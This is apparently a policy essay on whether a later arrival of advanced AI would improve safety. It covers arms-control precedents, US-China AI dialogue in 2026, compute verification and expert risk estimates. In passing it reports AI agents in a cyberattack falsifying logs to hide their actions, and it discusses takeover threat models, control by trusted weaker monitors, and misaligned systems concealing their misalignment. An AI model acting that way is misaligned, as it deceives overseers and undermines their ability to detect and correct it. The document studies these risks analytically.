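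Rivals can also share safety measures without a treaty. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. It lost nothing by doing so, because an accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans as much as anyone. An AI developer that found a reliable way to control its systems would have the same reason to share it, even with a competitor about to catch up.

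### How far the comparison goes

Seven cases are not enough to estimate how likely an agreement is after a given number of years. Six of them ended in treaties because races that end in treaties are better remembered, whereas Coe and Vaynman call arms control "exceedingly rare historically". The cases are also not independent, since most involve the same two superpowers in the same decades. The table shows which conditions were present when states reached agreements, but not how often the same conditions occurred without an agreement.

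Parity may also work differently for AI. By 1972 each superpower had thousands of warheads, so a few dozen hidden missiles would not have changed much. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because cheating on a complete ban matters more. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, whereas with most technologies a country that is behind has a slightly worse version. If AI progresses gradually, a small violation would gain little, and parity could support an agreement as it did in 1972. If AI could improve itself very quickly once it passed some threshold, a small lead might be decisive, and evenly matched rivals would have much more reason to cheat.

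Coe and Vaynman also expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, which are large and easy to tell from civilian ships. The large data centers that train frontier models are more like warships because they are expensive, slow to build and hard to hide, but finding one does not reveal what its computers are doing.

Waiting could be justified even if it only modestly raised the chance of an agreement. On the earlier assumptions, a three-year delay that wiped out a seven-month lead would lose the equivalent of 70 ordinary months of safety work and add 36. A treaty that secured three years of care at the critical moment would be worth 360, so the delay would make up for the net loss if it raised the chance of such a treaty by about nine percentage points. Three years is not long by the standards of past treaties. The limits on capital ships lasted until the end of 1936, when Japan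 left the system, and the ABM Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

The harder condition to meet is that the talks keep up with the technology. At the present growth rate, effective compute would increase about 2,200-fold during a three-year negotiation. Talks fell behind even in the slower nuclear race. The United States began to deploy missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1970, during the SALT I talks, and the resulting treaty limited launchers rather than warheads. Negotiators did not agree on limits for such missiles until SALT II in 1979, and the US Senate never ratified that treaty.

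## Talks between the United States and China, and how long verification would take

American and Chinese officials have discussed the risks of AI for about three years. They have agreed to keep talking and to warn each other about accidents. According to the American side, they have also agreed to keep humans in charge of major military operations. Neither government has publicly proposed using these talks to limit the development of frontier AI, or explained how it would check that the other was complying.

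### The record of official contact

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, at the first international summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. The signatories, 28 countries and the European Union, recognized that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate on understanding the risks, but the declaration sets no limits and provides for no inspections.

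In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI. 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, a Bulgarian newspaper report based on Chinese state radio, says they talked about technological risks and global governance, and that China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. That November, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed before 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

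Xi raised the subject again when he met Trump in South Korea in October 2025, listing AI among the areas where the two countries could work together. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025) found the White House's response unclear. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, which Trump skipped, Xi then proposed a global body to govern AI (Regan, *China's Xi in the limelight at Pacific summit*, 2025).

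In May 2026, the US and Chinese presidents met in Beijing and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. In September, trade negotiators held what China's Commerce Ministry called the first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had already met in Geneva, so calling this dialogue the first suggests that it did not build on the earlier meeting.

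Xi visited Washington later that month. On September 25 and 26, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI. China's Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House did not say when the incident channel would start, which incidents would count or what information each side would share.

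| Date | Contact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit | Joint declaration on AI risks |
| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | Exchange of views |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| October 2025 | Trump and Xi in South Korea | Chinese proposal to cooperate on AI |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreement to start a dialogue |
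| September 2026 | Trade talks, then Xi's visit to Washington | First round of the new dialogue, plan for an incident channel |
| November 19, 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Spoken understanding on military AI |

The governments had promised another exchange by November. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), this meant the presidents' next meeting. That meeting took place in Shenzhen during the 2026 APEC summit. But the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported on November 21 that the two sides had confirmed a separate round of the dialogue for November 27. Neither government appears to have announced by the end of the month whether that round took place or what resulted from it.

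### What the presidents said in Shenzhen

Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States would "oppose any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would control or stifle AI, although he also said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management (The Daily Jagran, 2026). Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026).

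After the summit, Trump sounded more willing to regulate. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. This is compatible with his earlier statement if he objects to worldwide rules but would accept a light agreement with China alone. That position would rule out Beijing's preferred arrangement, which gives the United Nations the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

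Trump's position matters more if advanced AI arrives early. His term ends in January 2029, so if advanced AI arrived in 2028, governments would have only the agreements he had been willing to sign. If it arrived later, another president would have a chance to negotiate, though that president could be more hostile to an agreement.

The most concrete result from Shenzhen concerns military AI. Bessent told CNBC that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that no major operation should start without one. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. China's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans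 in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide what counts as a major operation.

This promise would be very hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would have little evidence of whether an officer really considered a machine's recommendation before approving it.

### The Chinese case against slowing down

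China officially holds that AI needs international cooperation and that American policy obstructs it. In July, Xi called for a "symphony of international cooperation" instead of a solo performance by one country. Four months later, the United States and nine other countries signed an agreement on AI supply chains, and a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman responded that no one should form closed, exclusive circles in AI (Zeng (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

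Some Chinese experts argue that American calls for a slowdown are a way to contain China. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* made this case in a September article, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik republished as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). It argues that the American executives who want to slow down and the officials who refuse to do so share the goal of keeping China behind. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, predicted that no company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, thought the talk of runaway AI gave companies an excuse for huge investments that had not yet produced an overwhelming advantage.

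The experts are right about part of Amodei's proposal, which depends on tighter export controls and a larger American lead. To Beijing, a plan for the leader to secure its lead and then invite everyone to slow down resembles the 1964 proposal to freeze missile numbers, which the Soviet Union refused while it was behind.

Ma's prediction has proved less accurate. OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August, and it announced another pause within days of the article. The article also included no Chinese expert who thought the danger might justify slowing down, so it is better evidence of the official line than of the range of opinion in China.

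Beijing might also feel less urgency because its companies are behind. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, writes that the Chinese government takes many AI risks seriously and regulates AI more systematically than Washington does, but that AI capable of accelerating its own development does not yet seem imminent in China. He describes the Chinese view as being that the Americans are welcome to slow down if their own systems frighten them, and that China will continue. If this is right, Chinese interest in limits should grow as Chinese labs approach the same capabilities. That would be one benefit of a shrinking lead.

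Chinese commentators have nonetheless suggested a practical agenda. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the November dialogue first define "major risk" and severe loss of control. The two sides would then settle which incidents each must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one fails to report. The account also wants other countries to take part. Gilad Abiri's November article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), said the next subject to discuss should be what developers must do before they release a system.

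Bessent had said two weeks earlier that the two countries would share methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The stated positions are therefore closest on reporting incidents and testing models, neither of which would slow AI development much.

### What an incident channel requires

Even a hotline needs preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). He said one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments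 to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

In the Hugging Face attack, the agents tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. If falsified logs misled a company, a government could pass on the company's false report in good faith. An agreement that relied on developers' own records of what their computers were doing would have the same weakness.

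### What inspectors would have to check

An agreement to limit frontier AI would have to cover computing power, because it is physical and expensive, whereas a better algorithm can be sent by email. The table lists four things an agreement could limit and how inspectors might check them.

| What the agreement limits | Means of checking | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of AI chips | Factory and sales records, serial numbers, spot checks | Smuggled chips, and chips that factories made before the count began |
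| Large data centers | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | Inspectors learn the size of the site but not its use |
| Large training runs | Saved copies of the model, training records, monitors on chips | Developers can split the work into smaller jobs |
| Release of dangerous models | Outside tests before release | Testers need access to unreleased models |

The last item is easier for Washington than for Beijing. The leading Chinese models have mostly been open-weight, so American and British government testers could download and examine them without China's permission, while the best American models are closed. But testing an open-weight model after release is too late to stop people from copying it, so both countries would need to give outside testers access before release.

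In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes a way to check training runs. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. The developer would keep enough records of the training run to prove to an inspector how it produced those weights. Governments would also track the chip supply so that nobody could collect a large number of unmonitored chips. If an inspector found a snapshot that did not belong to any declared run, the developer would have to explain it.

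Inspectors would not need to look at every chip. Suppose that a secret run used a fraction $f$ of a country's chips, that each of those chips had kept a snapshot, and that inspectors examined $n$ chips at random. The chance of catching the run would be

$$1 - (1 - f)^n.$$

If the run used a tenth of the chips, a sample of 30 would catch it about 96% of the time. If it used 1% of them, inspectors would need to sample about 300 chips for a 95% chance of catching it. The required sample size depends on the share of chips in the run and hardly at all on the total. Counting every chip correctly is therefore harder than sampling them, and inspectors can't sample a chip that is missing from the register.

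Changes in how companies train models make verification harder. Basic training on raw text keeps thousands of chips working on one model for weeks, but SemiAnalysis projects that it now takes only a small share of the leading labs' compute. Later stages use a lot of compute to run the model on practice problems, which looks more like serving customers. An agreement that covered only the largest single training runs would therefore miss much of what now improves models. Covering the rest would require distinguishing research from commercial use inside the same data center.

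Inspections could also reveal too much, a problem Coe and Vaynman found in other arms races. A frontier data center holds model weights that a rival would want to steal, and Washington already accuses Chinese companies of copying American models. Trump gave a simpler reason for refusing access when he told reporters in September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, about twice what most measurements suggest.

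Any workable check would therefore have to establish one narrow fact, such as whether a run stayed below a limit, without showing the inspector anything else. Arms controllers found such a check for missiles in the 1980s, using a sensor at a single factory gate. For AI, Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) describe six approaches that could eventually work together in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, including security features in the chips, separate devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. They caution that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the technologies.

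### How long it would take

Some checks could start within months. Satellites already photograph data centers, and governments could require companies to declare their chips. The 90-day deadline in the American rule on renting chips abroad shows how quickly a government can begin collecting information when it acts alone. An agreement would take much longer, because inspectors need a legal right to enter sites, and treaties can take years to come into force.

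Monitors inside chips would take longest, since companies must first develop them and then replace or outnumber the chips already in use. If the world's stock of AI compute grows $g$-fold a year and nobody retires an old chip, the share without monitors $t$ years after factories begin to install them is

$$\frac{1}{g^{\,t}}.$$

| Yearly growth of compute | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
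|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 67% | 44% | 30% | 13% |
| 2-fold | 50% | 25% | 13% | 3% |
| 3-fold | 33% | 11% | 4% | 0.4% |

Suppose it takes three years to design the monitors, test them against owners who want to defeat them, and put them into production. If compute doubles every year, monitored chips would provide about seven-eighths of all compute after another three years. A program that began at the start of 2027 would reach that point at the start of 2033, which would be about five years too late if advanced AI arrives in 2028 and about two years early if it arrives in 2035.

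If AI came late because investment had slumped and compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, reaching the same coverage would take five years instead of three, pushing it to the start of 2035. Most of the extra time would be spent waiting for old chips to become unimportant. Attaching separate monitors to existing data centers would avoid much of this delay, if engineers can make them reliable.

If advanced AI arrives in 2028, governments would have to rely on declarations, satellite images, visits and whistleblower reports. These might be enough to verify a limit on the very largest training runs, but are unlikely to be enough for a halt to all frontier research. An arrival in 2035 would allow much better verification, but in this example only if development of the verification methods starts by the beginning of 2029.

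### The window that a Chinese chip industry could close

The extra time also has a drawback for verification. At present, a few companies outside China make nearly all advanced AI chips, or the machines and memory those chips require. Their records would show roughly how many chips exist and who first bought them, without inspectors having to enter China, much as countries could count missile silos by satellite.

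Even now the records would be incomplete. A sales register would list the chips that China rents abroad under the wrong country and miss the smuggled ones. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports IFP's forecast that smuggled chips would provide 7% of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. But if China's total compute is about a tenth of America's, the smuggled chips would equal only 0.7% of American compute.

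A self-sufficient Chinese industry would be a much larger hiding place. Suppose that China's chip output is a fraction $q$ of American output and that it hides a fraction $h$ of it. The hidden chips then equal $hq$ of American output, and to keep them below a limit $x$, inspectors can afford to miss no more than

$$h = \frac{x}{q}.$$

If the Chinese chips that inspectors missed could not exceed 1% of American output, inspectors could miss half of Huawei's current output, which is at most about 2% of America's. They could miss only a tenth of Chinese output if it reached a tenth of American output, and only one chip in a hundred if the two were equal. Inspectors would therefore need to be far more accurate if Chinese output moved closer to America's, as people expect over a long timeline.

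At the present growth rate, a hidden project with 1% of America's compute would be about 21 months behind the frontier if it copied nothing from the leaders. That is a wide margin while everyone keeps working, but under a worldwide halt, the project would reach the frontier in under two years if it kept growing at that rate. A long halt would therefore need stricter inspections than an agreement that only slowed development.

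Anyone who expects advanced AI by 2035 has to guess whether this window will still be open then. Bessent said in November that China was buying few H200 chips while it tried to build its own industry, and that it was "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He was defending American export policy, but China's shortage of advanced chipmaking machines supports his assessment.

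Strict licensing gives the US government a fuller list of who has which chips, but it also encourages Chinese companies to buy domestic chips that no American list includes. China's Commerce Ministry said that the November rule violated the presidents' understandings. If Beijing sees chip tracking as a way to hold China back, it will be harder to persuade it to accept the same tracking as part of a treaty.

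### Two replies

People who favor waiting can answer that inspectors could still monitor chips made in China. Factories that make advanced chips are enormous, fixed in place and dependent on specialized machines, so China could declare them and admit inspectors, as countries do with chemical plants. Inspectors could count finished chips as they left the factory without seeing their designs. These counts would be more informative than sales records from Taiwan or the United States, which do not show where a chip went after its first sale.

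The weak point is that China would have to consent, and would presumably demand the same access to American facilities. Inspectors would also need to work out how many chips the factories had made before they arrived. An agreement to declare the factories while they are still small would make this easier, even if advanced AI arrives late. There would be few past chips to account for, and each new one could be registered as it left the factory.

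The other reply is that countries have more reason to sign an agreement when they are equals, as SALT I suggests, and China would be closer to equal if it made all its own chips. Trump's refusal to "open it up" while the United States is ahead is a small piece of evidence for this, because he would no longer have that reason to refuse if the lead disappeared.

Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks cooperation is harder now because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship can bear. If he is right, the worst time to negotiate is while China is catching up, and a delay that ended during that period would reduce the US lead without bringing the equality that might make a treaty possible.

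Parity would not solve the problem of inspection. SALT I depended on satellite monitoring as well as parity, and China would reach parity in chips just as it stopped being possible to count its chips from outside the country. A long timeline would help only if monitoring improved at least as quickly as China's chip industry grew.

### What the time since Bletchley has bought

In the two years after the Geneva meeting, the two governments produced one sentence about nuclear weapons, but in 2026 the presidents met three times and set up a dialogue. They plan to meet again in Florida in December. Diplomacy sped up after AI models began to alarm officials. By May, Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos had made AI cyberattacks a topic of discussion, and the September summit followed the attack on Hugging Face. Bessent also named uncontrollable AI agents as a possible subject for the talks.

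This suggests that dangerous events do more than the passage of time to bring governments together. If so, governments might negotiate little during a delay in which AI stayed harmless, while even a year's delay now, with worrying systems already in use, could be more useful than several quiet years. It also supports Amodei's claim that slowing down makes more sense today than it did in 2023.

The earlier estimate was that a three-year delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a three-year treaty by about nine percentage points. The three years since Bletchley do not seem to have raised it that much. A reporting channel might make a treaty slightly more likely, because governments that exchange honest warnings learn whether they can believe each other, but this one still has no agreed rules. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes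 linger* describes a friendly meeting that left the disputes over chips unresolved.

The governments also did not start work in those years on the equipment that takes longest to install. None of the AI chips made since the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration had to carry a monitor. If the world's AI computing power has doubled every year since then, those chips provide about seven-eighths of the computing power now in use.

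## Forecasts and expert estimates of how timelines change the lead and the risk

A few people have estimated, from their own judgement, how likely China is to lead and how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe if advanced AI arrives in a particular year. These probabilities can't be derived from the history of arms control or the talks so far. The estimates are guesses, but combining them shows which disagreements matter most.

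### Who would be ahead in 2027, 2035 and 2045

In January 2026, Forethought compared three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For 2027, the two authors, Mia and Will, expect one of today's leading American labs to get there first, with no binding international agreement on AI in place. For 2035, they think the United States would probably still lead, but they see a substantial chance that China would, especially if it could make its own advanced chips. For 2045, they think the two countries are about equally likely to lead.

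Chips are only part of their reason. They also expect a later takeoff to depend more on building huge numbers of chips and less on better software, and they think China may be better at expanding industrial production quickly.

Mia and Will separately estimated the chance of a "decisive strategic advantage", a position strong enough for one country to dominate all others. Will also estimated how likely the United States was to beat China to AGI. The last column of the table is the product of his two figures, which assumes that either country would be equally likely to gain such an advantage if it won the race.

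| AI research automated by the end of | Mia: US gains decisive advantage | Mia: China gains it | Will: US beats China | Will: any country gains decisive advantage | Will: China gains it (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 85% | 10% | 95% | 90% | 5% |
| 2035 | 55% | 30% | 80% | 75% | 15% |
| 2045 | 35% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 30% |

Will and Mia both think China's chances improve greatly with time, but Mia's figures for China are about twice those implied by Will's. By 2045, Will gives a 40% chance that nobody would dominate, while Mia's figures leave a 15% chance.

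The authors call their note rough research and describe several other numbers in the same table as "illegible guesses", meaning they cannot spell out their reasoning. They don't use that label for the United States and China figures, but they don't derive those from data either.

### A falling chance of winning and the size of the lead

These estimates concern who will be ahead, but the argument about timelines depends on the size of the lead. Converting one to the other requires an assumption about uncertainty. Suppose the American lead at a given date follows a bell curve around an average of seven months, the average on Epoch AI's index. If the United States has a 95% chance of being ahead, the standard deviation, which measures the curve's spread, must be 4.3 months.

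If the spread stays the same, Will's 80% for 2035 implies that the average American lead will have fallen to 3.6 months. But forecasts usually become less certain further into the future. If the spread has doubled by 2035, the same 80% implies an average lead of 7.2 months, about as long as it is now.

| Date | Chance that the US is ahead | Average US lead, same spread | Average gap whoever leads, same spread | Average US lead, doubled spread | Average gap whoever leads, doubled spread |
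|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 95% | 7.0 months | 7.2 months | – | – |
| 2035 | 80% | 3.6 months | 4.5 months | 7.2 months | 9.1 months |
| 2045 | 50% | 0 | 3.4 months | 0 | 6.8 months |

Will's estimates do not show that parity is likely, because even odds on which country leads in 2045 are compatible with one being half a year ahead of the other. The estimates are worrying mainly for people who fear a Chinese lead in itself.

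An older forecast for 2035 is similar. In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, a writer on AI governance estimated about a 35% chance that China would catch up with Western companies by 2035. If catching up means getting within two months of the United States or passing it, the bell curves above give 36% with the same spread and 27% with the doubled one.

The American lead shrank until January 2025 but has not clearly shrunk since. This is consistent with a forecast of 35%, but also with one of 20% or 50%.

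The writer expected Beijing to try harder than ever to build its own chip industry, but acknowledged that American export controls may have made this much harder. That has held up, since Huawei's chip output is still a tiny fraction of America's. The suggestion that more than 50 companies might be racing by 2030 looks too high if it means companies near the frontier, since there were about nine of those in 2026.

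The writer also gave a 70% chance that, if AGI arrived before 2030, national policy would not have had strong positive effects. An example of a strong measure was forcing labs to isolate their best models during training. The White House accord imposes no such requirement, and OpenAI chose on its own to cut its training off from the live internet.

### Why takeover could still be less likely later

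Although Mia and Will expect China to gain ground, they judge that a later arrival of advanced AI reduces the chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. Governments, charities and companies would have more time to notice the danger and pay for research on it. Science, including cybersecurity and the study of AI, would have another eight to 18 years to advance, possibly with help from AI of about today's ability.

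Their last reason is that they expect a later takeoff to be slower. AI could speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. Software is the quickest route and probably the first that AI will automate, so an early takeoff would rely on it and be fast. A later one would depend more on factories, which take time to build.

Speed matters to them because the most practical plans for preventing a takeover use weaker, trusted models to monitor and train stronger ones. If each generation is far more capable than the last, the trusted models soon become too weak to do this.

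Forethought thinks the best argument against longer timelines is that they give developers more time to switch to a training method that makes AI harder to control. Today's models learn first from human writing, which gives them a good understanding of human values and may make them unusually easy to train to behave well. A system that had learned only by trying to win strategy games could be much harder to train to behave well. Forethought still thinks the overall risk is quite likely lower on longer timelines, but gives no percentages.

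A slower takeoff would also lengthen the leader's lead when it matters most. At present growth rates, having five to ten times a rival's compute gives a lead of about 7.5 to 11 months. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, the same advantage would give a lead of three to five weeks, compared with seven to nine weeks if progress were only five times as fast. An early arrival of advanced AI could therefore shrink a lead of months to a few weeks.

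### Estimates of risk by arrival date

Most surveys include questions about when AGI will arrive and how likely a catastrophe is, but not about how the risk depends on the arrival date. One forecaster noticed this gap and created a poll with a separate question for each possible arrival period. The forecaster's own answers were as follows.

| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival in this period | Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if it does |
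|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

An existential catastrophe here means one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The risk falls by five percentage points with each later period, so even a delay from the late 2020s until after 2060 would reduce it by only a quarter.

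The forecaster thought more time would help technical research somewhat, but was uncertain how it would affect efforts to coordinate, because the leading developers might by then not care about safety at all and might be harder to deal with. On balance, the forecaster thought more time would help slightly, since it would probably bring more warning incidents. Similar considerations appeared in the 2023 disagreement over warning incidents and competition, but the forecaster weighed them the other way.

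Newer surveys offer only indirect evidence. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders and thinkers on existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent loss of control before 2100. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25) and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Differences in timelines account for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates.

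Even a strong correlation between expecting AGI soon and being worried about it would not show how any one person thought the risk would change if AGI came ten years later. People who expect AGI soon could be more worried than people who expect it late simply because they have different temperaments or different ideas of how AI works. The organizers also chose the guests, and one critic estimated that the circle they came from represents about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk.

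### Estimates of risk by size of lead

In early 2026, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the overall chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 40%. He thought the chance would be around 20% if Anthropic led its rivals by three months and used that time for safety. He expected it to be substantially lower with a lead of two or three years used well, though he gave no figure and thought such a lead unlikely.

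The drop from 40% to 20% reflects more than the three-month lead, because the 20% estimate is for a leader that cares about safety, while the 40% estimate averages over all kinds of leaders. A careless company with a three-month lead might be no safer than one with no lead.

Greenblatt also doubts that anyone can hold a lead for long without much better security. He thinks the most capable foreign governments could easily steal a model from today's AI companies. A theft would wipe out the lead at once, whether it happened in 2028 or 2035. Better security is one of the few ways a later arrival of advanced AI could increase a usable lead, if companies used the extra time to protect their models.

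He suggests that a country with more compute could match the amount its rival uses for capabilities and devote the rest to safety. The country could then give safety research far more resources without being overtaken. But he warns that during a fast takeoff, cutting the compute for capabilities to a fifth or a tenth might add little calendar time. The extra compute for safety would then help only with problems that more compute can solve.

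Daniel Kokotajlo thinks a lead of a few months is not enough. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he says he expects developers to have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs. An intelligent system that knew it was misaligned might also hide this until it was too late to correct. He thinks the work will probably take more than a year, and that even a decade would probably not be enough for human researchers working without AI.

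If Kokotajlo is right, the second premise of the argument about timelines is much weaker, because a seven-month lead would be too short to make AI safe and losing it would matter little. If Greenblatt is right, three months could matter a lot if a careful developer has the lead.

### How likely an agreement is

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, proposed a way to get more time than any lead would provide. Its *AI 2040* describes "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the writers, told Axios that development under the plan would take perhaps a decade instead of a single year (*First look*, 2026).

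Plan A deliberately gives up the lead. Developers would publish how they train their models, and other companies and countries would catch up. The plan's supporters regard this as a benefit because it would prevent a few companies or one government from controlling the most powerful systems.

Its writers put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks there would still be about a 15% risk of total catastrophe if it did. Overall, he expects that humanity will not solve the problem in time. He thinks AI systems would probably turn against people under current conditions.

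The main danger of such a deal is that it could collapse. Computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, so a renewed race might start with ten or even a hundred times as much. Plan A would address this by destroying data centers built after the deal began. Tom Davidson, a critic quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, fears that a failed deal would produce a rapid takeoff even where a lack of computing power would otherwise have kept it slow.

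The reviewer is less worried. He thinks the most important factor is how much researchers know about controlling AI when the race restarts, and they would have learned more during the pause. The dispute over late arrival is the same, since in both cases people gain knowledge but scarce computing power no longer slows AI development.

### How few people the numbers come from

The estimates of risk with a lead and with an agreement are not independent. *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists six authors for the plan, including Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo also started the 2020 discussion of early and late arrival. A small network of researchers has therefore supplied much of the argument and many of the numbers people use to test it.

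These estimates also share the assumptions that AI could plausibly seize control, that automated research will speed up progress, and that the United States and China are the two countries that matter. Someone who rejected the first assumption would find the risk figures much too high for every date and every size of lead.

The estimates can also change quickly. Lawfare introduced an interview with Kokotajlo about the plan by mentioning that he had already revised his estimate of its chances.

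No one has a record of accurate forecasts of this kind. AGI will arrive on only one date, so nobody will learn what would have happened on the others. Even for the actual date, a single outcome would be weak evidence of whether 20% or 40% was the better estimate.

### A combined calculation

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It puts Greenblatt's estimates of risk by lead together with Kokotajlo's estimate of the risk under an agreement. Let $a$ be the chance of an agreement and $r(L)$ the risk without one when the leader is $L$ months ahead. The overall risk is

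$$P = 0.15\,a + (1-a)\,r(L).$$

Greenblatt's three-month estimate gives $r(3) = 20\%$. His overall estimate of 40% is used as the risk in a race with no lead. The 10% risk for a two-year lead is an assumption, as he said only that such a lead would be substantially safer. Linear interpolation between these points gives 18% for a seven-month lead. If advanced AI arrives early, with the present lead and a 5% chance of an agreement, the overall risk is about 18%.

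The table gives the risk if advanced AI arrives late, for three leads and three chances of an agreement. The 60% chance of an agreement in the last column is far above what Plan A's writers expect.

| Lead at late arrival | 5% chance of agreement | 20% chance | 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 18% | 17% | 16% |
| 3 months | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| None | 39% | 35% | 25% |

On these numbers, shrinking the lead from seven months to three barely changes the risk, but losing the last three months doubles it. A later arrival of advanced AI would have to raise the chance of an agreement to 43% to offset the drop to three months, and to 89% to offset the loss of the whole lead.

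The calculation so far leaves out what researchers learn while they wait. If extra research and a slower takeoff reduced the risk without an agreement by 10%, that would offset the fall to a three-month lead, even if an agreement became no more likely. Offsetting the loss of the whole lead would take a 55% reduction. Forethought argues that extra research and a slower takeoff would reduce the risk but does not estimate by how much. The forecaster's poll answers imply a modest reduction, from 60% to 55%, or about a twelfth, which already includes any harm from competition.

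The value of an agreement varies even more, depending on what would happen without it. If the alternative is a careful leader seven months ahead, making an agreement ten percentage points more likely lowers the risk by only 0.3 points. If the alternative is a race without a lead, the same increase lowers it by 2.5 points. If we read Kokotajlo's "more likely than not" as 55% and assume that a lead of a few months makes no difference, it lowers the risk by four points. A delay that raised the chance of an agreement from 5% to 20% would then lower the risk by six points, and the shrinking lead would add no risk.

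An agreement reduces risk less if it might collapse. If Kokotajlo's 15% does not already account for that possibility, and one agreement in four broke down into a race without a lead, the risk under an agreement would be about 21%, which is higher than the 18% for a careful leader who is seven months ahead and has no agreement.

These estimates assume that the front-runner can use the whole national lead. If it can use only the leading company's margin of about seven weeks, the same straight lines give an overall risk of 29% for an early arrival. The risk would also be 29% for a late arrival if that margin and the chance of an agreement stayed the same, as long as China remained at least seven weeks behind.
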